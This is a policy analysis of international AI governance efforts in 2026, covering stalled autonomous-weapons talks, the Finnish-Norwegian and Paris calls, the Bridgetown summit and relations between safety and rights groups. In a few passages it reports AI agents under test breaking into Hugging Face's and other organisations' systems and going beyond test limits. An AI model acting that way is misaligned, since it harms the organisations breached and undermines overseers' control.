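Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstruction during the week, but added that the United States also wants more freedom to act. These accounts are compatible, because Russia's objection alone would have been enough under the consensus rule, whether or not others objected. It is impossible to say what the United States would have done if Russia had given way.

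Nakamitsu and the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thorneycroft, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the experts were only to formulate elements of an instrument. They are now to write the instrument itself, so the officials have a point. But this is a small step after so many years, and the hardest question, whether the rules will be binding, is still open. Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how well countries comply with existing protocols.

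### The option of leaving the Convention

Campaigners were in this position in 1996, when the Convention's members agreed on restrictions on landmines that many governments considered too weak. A group led by Canada negotiated a full ban outside the Convention the following year. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. In both cases, the years of talks in Geneva helped by showing which governments were serious and giving campaigners time to build a coalition.

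Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016. They have the votes in principle, but fewer states support the stronger commitments. The October resolution had the support of 163 states, about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven signed the proposal for negotiations in Geneva. Some of the others would rather have a weak agreement with Russia and the United States than a strong one without them.

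Better access for outsiders would not have changed the result in Geneva. By 2026 the campaigners could speak in the talks, had a precise demand, and had the support of the ICRC, the Secretary-General and most governments. But they had no way to impose consequences on the few governments that objected. An AI safety group invited to brief the Security Council will face the same difficulty, and will have only ten minutes to speak, while the weapons campaigners had ten years to make their case.

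Groups that want a treaty on loss of control also have less to bring to a new forum. The weapons experts have agreed on elements of an instrument that a breakaway group of countries could use as a first draft. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, so governments going ahead without the United States would first have to agree on what to prohibit.

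## Governments that took up safety demands: the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit

By mid-2026, safety groups had spent years asking governments for independent testing, incident reports and an international institution for AI, with little effect on UN texts. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, and Anthropic later found that its models had entered three other organisations' systems without permission. Dylan Welch wrote in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their tests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's digital envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that such incidents were the reason for the Bridgetown summit.

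### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The text is about a page long. The signatories mention the summer's incidents and the warnings of scientists and company executives, then make one demand of companies, one of governments and one of UN member states.

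#### Testing and independent evaluation

The signatories want companies to write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They add that qualified evaluators need enough access to assess the risks. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can switch off its safeguards or examine how it works inside.

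They do not explain who would make the testing mandatory, or what should happen to a model that fails. A company could let evaluators test its model, read a worrying report and release the model anyway. Yoshua Bengio went further that same week and asked the Security Council for licensing.

Testing before release would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. A useful protocol would also have to cover how a company contains a model during development, which the signatories do not mention.

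The United States already does part of this at home. According to Welch, the Trump administration has set up a review of models before release that is voluntary only in name. The administration objects to international rules, so other governments may find it easier to get American testers to share methods than to get the US government to sign a text.

#### Common standards and incident reports

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue had left incident reporting out of their four areas of convergence. One co-chair was Estonia's ambassador, and Estonia's prime minister was among the first to sign the call. The omission therefore probably reflected what the co-chairs thought all governments could accept, rather than what Estonia wanted.

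The signatories did not define a serious incident. They did not mention near misses either, which a company has the least reason to publicise.

Under the same demand, governments should make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. Pakistan had argued for this in Geneva, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the call. This promise to developing countries makes the rest of the text easier to accept for a government that worries more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

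#### An institution with capability thresholds

In their third and most ambitious demand, the signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI models cross capability thresholds.

In the English text, the thresholds apply to AI models, and the institution responds by calling a meeting. Some news reports made this sound stronger. The cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (in German) described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections. A fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), from Norway's public broadcaster NRK, said the institution would summon states that cross the limits.

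That could still be worth having. If a model became able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, governments would have an agreed reason to meet at once, without first arguing about whether the subject belonged on an agenda. But somebody would have to establish that the model had crossed the threshold, and only its developer might know. The third demand therefore depends on the first, because the institution would need evaluators with real access to find out.

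The signatories set no thresholds and created no agency, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

#### Who signed

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Region | Countries at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
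| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

This group was wider than the usual European coalition, though it included nobody from Latin America. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a copy of a UN News report. That is about one in six UN member states.

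The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad noted that the text gives no reason for the absence of the United States and China. Their absence matters most for the third demand, because an institution without them would set thresholds for models built mainly in countries that had not joined. António Guterres welcomed the call and invited experts at AI developers and safety institutes to contribute to the Scientific Panel's work.

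### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France produced its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron had brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some in person and some by video. Leaders of eight other countries took part, along with the US Treasury secretary, Bengio, civil society representatives and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral.

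The main difference from the Finnish-Norwegian call, which made demands of companies, is that companies signed the Paris Call too and made promises in it. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), in Spanish, gives a detailed account of those promises. They cover three subjects.

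Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for assessing and managing risks. It would use the work of an existing international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Evaluators would look at cyberattacks, at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and at loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would help countries with no testers of their own. But someone would have to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and the most alarming ones are the most likely to be withheld.

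The signatories promised stronger early warnings and better reporting of incidents, including possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation on such incidents. Governments also plan confidential channels through which employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation. This provision, which the Finnish-Norwegian text lacks, could be one of the more useful ones, because employees often know about a failed test long before a regulator does.

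On responsibility, developers agreed to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways to shut them down. The red lines campaign wants to prohibit systems that people cannot shut down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not on that list. The newspaper also noted that no official EU representative took part, although the EU has the most developed AI law of any of those involved. By 20 November the count was 17 states and ten developers, and three days later Macron put it at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

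Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute. The framework would need the government testers that both countries have, so their cooperation may matter more than their signatures.

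Libnanews reported that the Élysée announced no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA rightly complained that the text lacked enforcement. A company that broke its promise to admit evaluators would suffer some bad publicity, but journalists would be judging it by a standard it had helped write.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados jointly hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Gill said beforehand that a small state was a good place to widen a debate that usually centres on the countries with the most advanced AI. He also said that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier", because a weaker system can do harm wherever people use it without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

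Three days before the summit, UN News reported that organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online. Afterwards, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported more than 250, from governments, companies, AI safety institutions, universities and civil society. The higher figure may include more people online. The organisers expected ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

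One of the two roundtables was about managing AI risks across borders, including evaluating models, learning from incidents and building national capacity. The other was about access to AI, inclusion, and the representation of languages and cultures. Military AI was not on the agenda, though Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Gill explained why capacity belonged at a safety summit by noting that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A warning from a developer in California is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. The Scientific Panel had published a brief on capacity-building the day before, recommending that countries test models in their own languages.

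Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more direct than most of the diplomats. According to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026), she said yes when asked whether a frontier AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and yes when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the power to stop using a product to be a condition of buying it. Barbados could put that condition in a government contract without waiting for a treaty, but a developer might decide that such a small customer was not worth the trouble.

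#### The Call to Action

The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley reported that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Another proposal was for countries in the same region to pool AI processors.

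So the safety summit ended with an appeal that was largely about development. Development matters for safety because a government needs its own people and computers before it can evaluate a model, though safety groups may still find the appeal disappointing. It would also have been hard to attract participants to Barbados with an agenda that mattered only to the countries that build frontier AI.

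Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. She had an interest in saying so, but Gill had also named the call as part of the momentum behind the summit, and both the call and the summit included independent evaluation and incident reporting.

No government negotiated the Call to Action, and it is unclear who besides the hosts has joined it. The Berliner Zeitung found no commitment from the United States or China. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts named no donors. The UN's Advisory Body recommended a fund in 2024, and two years later it still has no budget.

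#### A framework within a year

Guterres also asked member states for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry these out alone. He wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, which goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian text.

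At the closing press conference, he called on states to "begin discussions" on the framework, which they could do in a single meeting. But Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (in Romanian) quotes him as also asking them to develop it over the next year, with independent and credible oversight. That would require an agreed text by about November 2027, so a government that wants to do little will naturally favor the first request.

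Gill said countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, with common terms and comparable evaluations so that one country could rely on another's work. He said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. He also suggested that it could help governments decide how to handle the risks that remain after testing, for instance through insurance or by preparing public services for failures.

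This is a sensible design for countries that disagree about regulation, but Guterres did not explain the most important part, which is who would carry out the "independent" oversight and whether developers would have to cooperate. If the overseers depend on national governments for access, they will learn about American and Chinese models only what those two governments allow.

The timetable is also awkward. Gill pointed to three meetings in 2027 where the work could continue: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20 summit falls after the one-year period ends, and Guterres will have left office long before then. He said he would advise his successor to pay close attention to controlling AI, but the successor is free to set other priorities.

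The table compares the three texts. Guterres presented his framework alongside the Call to Action, so its elements appear in the same column.

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Support by late November | 32 states and the European Commission | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders | The hosts; others unclear |
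| Evaluation | Mandatory testing before release; independent evaluators with enough access | A common framework and a public repository of results | Common approaches to testing; independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious ones | Early warnings, reports and channels for whistleblowers | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| International institution | States to explore one | Signatories to study a cooperation mechanism | Independent oversight, with no body named |
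| Money | None | None announced | No firm pledges |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

### Where the idea of an institution came from

The idea behind the third point of the Finnish-Norwegian call has a long history and was developed mostly by people outside government. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, proposing an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits. The following month, Guterres said he liked the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

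In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, including Bengio and employees of AI companies, worked out the options in more detail. Their paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions. One was a scientific commission, which the UN's Scientific Panel now resembles. Another would set standards for advanced AI, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.

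Safety groups took up the idea that autumn and kept asking for it while governments showed little interest.

| Date | Who proposed it | What the institution would do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and colleagues, OpenAI | Inspect projects above a threshold, require audits, restrict releases |
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Set standards, support countries, possibly monitor compliance |
| Autumn 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Coordinate governance, advise on standards, ensure that countries follow them |
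| September 2024 | Advisory Body | Nothing yet; perhaps monitor, verify and enforce if risks grew |
| September 2025 | Organisers of the red lines campaign | Write auditing methods and check the results |
| September 2026 | Finland, Norway and other signatories | Set standards, enable verification, convene states at capability thresholds |

Standards and verification appear in most of these proposals, so their presence in the call does not point to any particular author. Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but by then the comparison had been in speeches and newspapers for three years.

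The capability threshold is a slightly better clue, because fewer people had proposed an institution that would act when AI reached one. At the UN, safety groups had asked for thresholds, but OpenAI's essay had already combined them with an international authority. An official in Oslo could have got the idea of combining them from a company, a researcher, a campaigner or a colleague who had read their work.

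The governments left out the parts of earlier proposals that would have let anyone stop a dangerous model. The authority OpenAI proposed could have restricted a release, and the agency the Future of Life Institute proposed would have made countries follow the rules. The institution in the call can do neither. The signatories also ask states only to explore creating it, which a government can do indefinitely. These changes made the idea acceptable to 32 governments.

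An institution of this kind would also have competition. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it already has 37 members, according to the news site Arab 48, which summarised an analysis by Daniel Remler, a former US official. The organisation offers developing countries technology, training and a larger say in AI rules. Remler argues that China uses it to win support against American limits on chip exports. A country that can get computing power from China's organisation may see little reason to put diplomatic effort into one that offers standards.

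### What moved Finland and Norway

The call credits no adviser or outside organisation, though outside groups could still have given advice in private briefings. Finland and the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, were both AI "champions" for the UN's 2020 digital roadmap, but that is very weak evidence that the institute influenced a text written six years later, under a different Finnish president and prime minister.

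The incidents better explain the timing. Governments had known about the possible dangers for years, but in September 2026 they could point to companies whose agents had broken into real systems. Newspapers had already explained why the subject was urgent, so leaders who signed the text did not have to.

But the incidents are a weaker explanation for what the signatories asked for. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, Guterres was already asking for common baselines and ways to verify the risks of frontier systems. The signatories asked for capability thresholds and a new institution, whereas someone who had learned of AI risk only from that attack would probably have asked for better cybersecurity. This suggests that somebody involved knew the earlier proposals.

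Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people at AI companies, Anews reported. That September, Dario Amodei had called for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Such warnings help a prime minister because they make it hard for opponents to claim that regulation comes from people who dislike the industry. But 20 governments would have needed time to approve the text, so Støre and Stubb may have started work before the latest warnings.

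The two countries also acted partly for their own reasons, as neither has a leading AI developer. NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal could change. He agreed that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research. Stubb said the choice was to compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate.

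Norway had also organised an international agreement before, on cluster munitions, and an international text on AI suits a small, rich state that builds its reputation on diplomacy. This would help explain why Norway acted as an organiser instead of waiting to sign someone else's text.

The leaders probably acted in September because of the incidents and the company warnings, and Finland and Norway took the lead because of their own interests. Safety groups have a stronger claim to have kept the idea of an institution available than to have persuaded either government to adopt it, though evidence from officials who drafted the call could change that judgement. The idea's later spread will be easier to trace, because Guterres welcomed the call in almost the same words as its third point. If "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" appears in a UN draft in 2027, the Finnish-Norwegian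 text will be the most likely source.

### Should governments enforce existing law first?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought the call was a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that people were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against computer attacks, and to hold developers liable. He argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

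He is right about the delay. The Bridgetown summit produced a request to begin discussions, and the autonomous weapons talks show how long discussions can last. A prosecutor or regulator with powers under existing law can act without the consent of 193 governments. Agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, the sort of act computer crime laws were written for.

But those laws generally require proof that someone meant to break in. A developer whose agent attacked a company during a badly designed test may have been careless without intending an attack, and a court would have to decide whether carelessness was enough. Civil claims for damages could be easier, although the victim would still have to find out what happened in the developer's test.

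European AI law has the same gap. Huijts finds in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report incidents, but generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. An incident like those of the summer could therefore fall outside it. Mathias K. Hauglid criticises the Act more sharply in *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse* (2026), a Norwegian opinion piece. He compares relying on it to prevent an AI apocalypse to expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents.

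The EU could close some of the gap by amending its law, without any new international institution. But that would do little for countries outside the EU. If an AI agent attacked a Barbadian bank, Barbados would still depend on European or American officials to investigate and would have no right to see their findings. Shared incident reports would help with that problem even if every existing law were perfectly enforced.

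Leaving safety to agreements between companies also creates a legal problem. Huijts warns that developers who coordinate the pace of their work could break EU competition law, especially if they restrict innovation or make it harder for new rivals to enter the market. He thinks carefully limited talks on safety standards may be lawful. Government standards would reduce this problem, since competitors would no longer have to agree among themselves on how much testing is enough.

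In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on testing before release and independent audits. These countries could also share testing facilities and a system for tracking incidents. This approach falls between national enforcement and a new global agency. Macron, whose country has a large market, made a similar argument about market access at Bridgetown.

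This would answer part of Spielkamp's complaint, because each country could punish a company that broke the rules. But a developer could threaten to withhold its newest model from the first country to act, and businesses there would soon ask their government for an exemption.

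## Safety groups and the human rights and development groups beside them

Most of the civil society organisations at the UN's AI meetings work on human rights, privacy, press freedom, gender equality or economic development. They want some of the same rules for AI companies as safety groups do, usually for different reasons. Several think governments have spent too much time on future dangers.

### What the coalitions want

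These organisations often act through coalitions, since few small charities can follow every UN process alone. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) has 25 members, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa. In its submission to the Global Dialogue on 7 May, it asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality. It also asked for governments and companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for and preventing likely violations throughout the life of an AI system.

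The coalition asked the Dialogue to move beyond "a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and to start from "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks". It listed harms that already exist, such as fake sexual images of real women and poor conditions for the workers who label training data.

The Global Digital Justice Forum (2026), which campaigns for people in developing countries, is more concerned with economic power. In a submission dated the same day, it complained that companies take local knowledge without paying for it, and that powerful countries press poorer ones into bad digital trade deals. It asked for a "CERN for AI", a publicly financed network of research centres named after the European physics laboratory. It argued that private investors avoid such projects because the risks are high and the returns low.

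The forum also said that debates on AI safety "tend to be dominated by a pro-industry approach". Yet it began its case for stricter rules by citing the International AI Safety Report. It asked for mandatory risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems and audits afterwards, a request most safety groups could support.

The groups disagree more seriously about open models. Development groups like them because a university in Dhaka or Dakar can adapt one to a local language without depending on an American supplier. Safety groups worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because safety groups rarely worry about the small models that suit slow internet connections.

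Computing power could divide them too. Development groups want more countries to have it, while some plans for controlling AI depend on inspectors being able to find and count the chips. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), who work on the digital rights project MAP-AI, suggest shared regional centres with independently certified hardware and software. This could be a compromise, because a few shared centres would be easier to inspect than hundreds of private ones.

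### Three statements compared

MAP-AI spoke at the co-chairs' consultation on 18 March 2026. The text of its statement is in *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* by Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues (2026). In late July, MAP-AI and four other coalitions published a joint read-out report on the Dialogue. The report is on the Global Network Initiative's website. The table lists both alongside the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

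| Subject | MAP-AI, 18 March 2026 | Five coalitions, July 2026 | Global Call, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not named; human oversight is more urgent as systems "grow more agentic" | Human control will become "increasingly difficult" |
| Independent evaluation | No request | Benchmarks based on human rights law instead of "vendor-led metrics"; social audits | Not named; red lines must be "verifiable" |
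| Red lines | A moratorium on uses that violate human rights | Prohibitions or moratoria, with six examples | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Company liability | Ways to hold companies to their commitments | International cooperation to fix gaps in liability law | Providers "accountable to shared thresholds"; no mention of liability |
| Concentration of power | Unequal power among participants | AI's benefits go mostly to countries outside the developing world | Not mentioned |
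| Access to computing | Public finance for AI capabilities, as a topic for a working group | No direct request; support for local data and models | Not mentioned |

MAP-AI's statement is mostly about who should take part in the Dialogue and how, so the omission of loss of control does not mean that MAP-AI opposed discussing it. The read-out report is much longer than the statement, and the Global Call is shorter than both. The Global Call's organisers ask for audits and an international inspection body elsewhere.

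All three want governments to stop some uses of AI, although MAP-AI did not use the term "red lines" in March. The five coalitions listed mass surveillance using faces or other bodily data, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, systems that enable lethal force, targeting decisions without meaningful human control, and systems that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. They wanted the list in the co-chairs' summary. But two of the six examples concern weapons, which governments had excluded from the Dialogue, so the co-chairs probably could not have adopted the whole list.

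The coalitions were much more specific about liability than the Global Call was. They wanted courts to be able to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the law to divide responsibility among the companies that build and run a system. This would help someone who loses a welfare payment because of faulty software, but it offers less to someone who fears a permanent loss of human control, because a lawsuit would come too late.

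Some of the five coalitions overlap. The Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre run MAP-AI, and both also belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition. A diplomat counting the coalitions' endorsements has as much reason to be careful as when counting those of safety groups that share founders and donors.

### Safety demands in the rights groups' texts

"Red lines" is the most visible phrase the two sides share. In *Drawing the Line* (3 July 2026), the rights group Global Partners Digital called for enforceable red lines to become "the minimum common denominator for accountability". It defined them as prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights. Its examples were mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, and it described the danger as "not a distant risk but a present reality".

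The Global Call had made the phrase more prominent ten months earlier, and may have encouraged Global Partners Digital to use it. But the demand itself is older. The UN human rights office called for moratoria on high-risk AI in 2021, and rights groups cite that call in their submissions, so they may have used a newly popular phrase for something they already wanted.

The July report's reference to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, long a standard subject for safety groups, is better evidence that a safety concern spread. The Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global Digital Justice Forum both helped write that report, and neither had mentioned these threats in May. However, by then they had also heard two days of speeches in Geneva and read the Scientific Panel's report, so the idea may not have come directly from a safety group.

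MAP-AI's texts changed even more over the same months. In March it did not ask for AI models to be evaluated. On 29 July its leaders wrote that "independent stakeholders outside of the private sector" should define and carry out assessments. They also wanted standard categories for incident reports and independent AI safety institutes in more regions. They suggested studying when a government should be able to order a "mandatory safety pause", a bolder proposal than most of those safety groups made in Geneva.

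Hickok and her co-authors credit the Scientific Panel with the findings behind these ideas. Safety researchers had supplied some of the Panel's evidence on testing, so their work probably reached MAP-AI through the Panel. But the Panel cannot be the only source, because MAP-AI's organisers had asked for shared incident-reporting frameworks in May, before the Panel published anything, and had discussed AI safety and testing at their own event in Delhi in February.

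Safety groups often neglect the risk that a government with the power to order a company to switch off an AI system could use that power to silence a service its critics rely on. MAP-AI therefore proposes checks on emergency powers from the start. A safety group that asks for a "kill switch" would need to show how to prevent this abuse before many rights groups would support the proposal.

### Rights and development concerns in the safety groups' texts

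Safety groups have also moved in the other direction, but have mostly added subjects and facts rather than demands. In 2023 the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* made a standard safety argument. It centred on large AI systems that "cannot currently be reliably aligned with human values" and requested more research into how such systems work inside.

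Some of the groups were already working with others by then. The Future of Life Institute prepared its joint submission to the Compact with 24 other organisations. These included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and four Latin American bodies, but no African ones.

By 2026 safety groups often wrote about rights as well. The contents page of The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (February 2026) lists children's safety and "Human rights & justice" alongside loss of control. In its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Centre for Future Generations complained, as a digital rights group might have, that few decisions about AI's future are "subject to democratic deliberation at the international level".

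The Future of Life Institute went furthest in its June 2026 fact sheet. It told diplomats that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes in a year. It also estimated that fewer than 20% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over half in some countries. But the institute made no demands in the sheet, and did not even ask for models to be tested in the languages they handle badly.

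The clearest requests for local-language testing came from the human rights and development groups. The Tech Global Institute, a member of the Global Digital Rights Coalition, asked the Dialogue for regional AI audit units and multilingual benchmarks, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. "Global Majority" is the rights groups' usual term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America. MAP-AI's leaders argued in July that poor language coverage is a safety risk as well as a form of exclusion. Safety groups could easily adopt this request, because a safeguard that works only in English protects a minority of the world's users.

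Safety groups also have a practical reason to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while people became more concerned about AI when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. One of the researchers worked at the Centre for Future Generations. Safety groups may therefore have changed their wording partly because of research on persuasion, and not only because they listened to rights groups.

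The exchange has been uneven. Rights coalitions now ask for independent assessment and incident reports, which safety groups have long demanded. Safety groups have included rights and development in their texts, but have been slower to sign requests for money, computing power or testing in neglected languages.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many rights groups suspect that safety groups' warnings make their own work harder. In 2023, after leading researchers and company executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. That October, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League warned that hypothetical dangers could divert money and lawmakers' attention.

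According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), critics say that a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters uses up talent, funding and attention that should go to people whom AI is already harming. Many of those people belong to groups that governments already neglect. The argument rests on the fact that conference hours, foundation budgets and diplomats' reading time are limited.

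*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risk entirely, but objects to treating it as the most important risk, because wealthy countries would then be trying to reduce future suffering while overlooking present suffering, such as the effects of online misinformation in Kenya. In her *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson said a successful Dialogue would contain "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat.

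*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps needed to prove that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. Critics who say that such talk creates hype, which brings investment and then more harm, must show that the talk caused the investment, when the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They must then show that the investment took attention away from present harms. The distraction claim is more plausible for company executives, who could well divert lawmakers from present dangers by warning about distant ones while resisting regulation.

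Safety groups usually reply that work on either kind of concern can help with the other. If a law made companies open their models to outside testers, the testers could find both discrimination and deception. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics share worries about transparency, weak governance and results that others cannot reproduce. They suggest starting with problems that both fields need to solve.

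AI experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose the three kinds of risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. Rights groups and safety groups each had one of their main concerns near the top of the list, but neither could claim that most experts shared its priorities.

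### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

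| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States |

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

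On a five-point scale, the catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though concern about these harms should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The rise in belief about immediate harms was smaller in the third study, and no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for running many tests.

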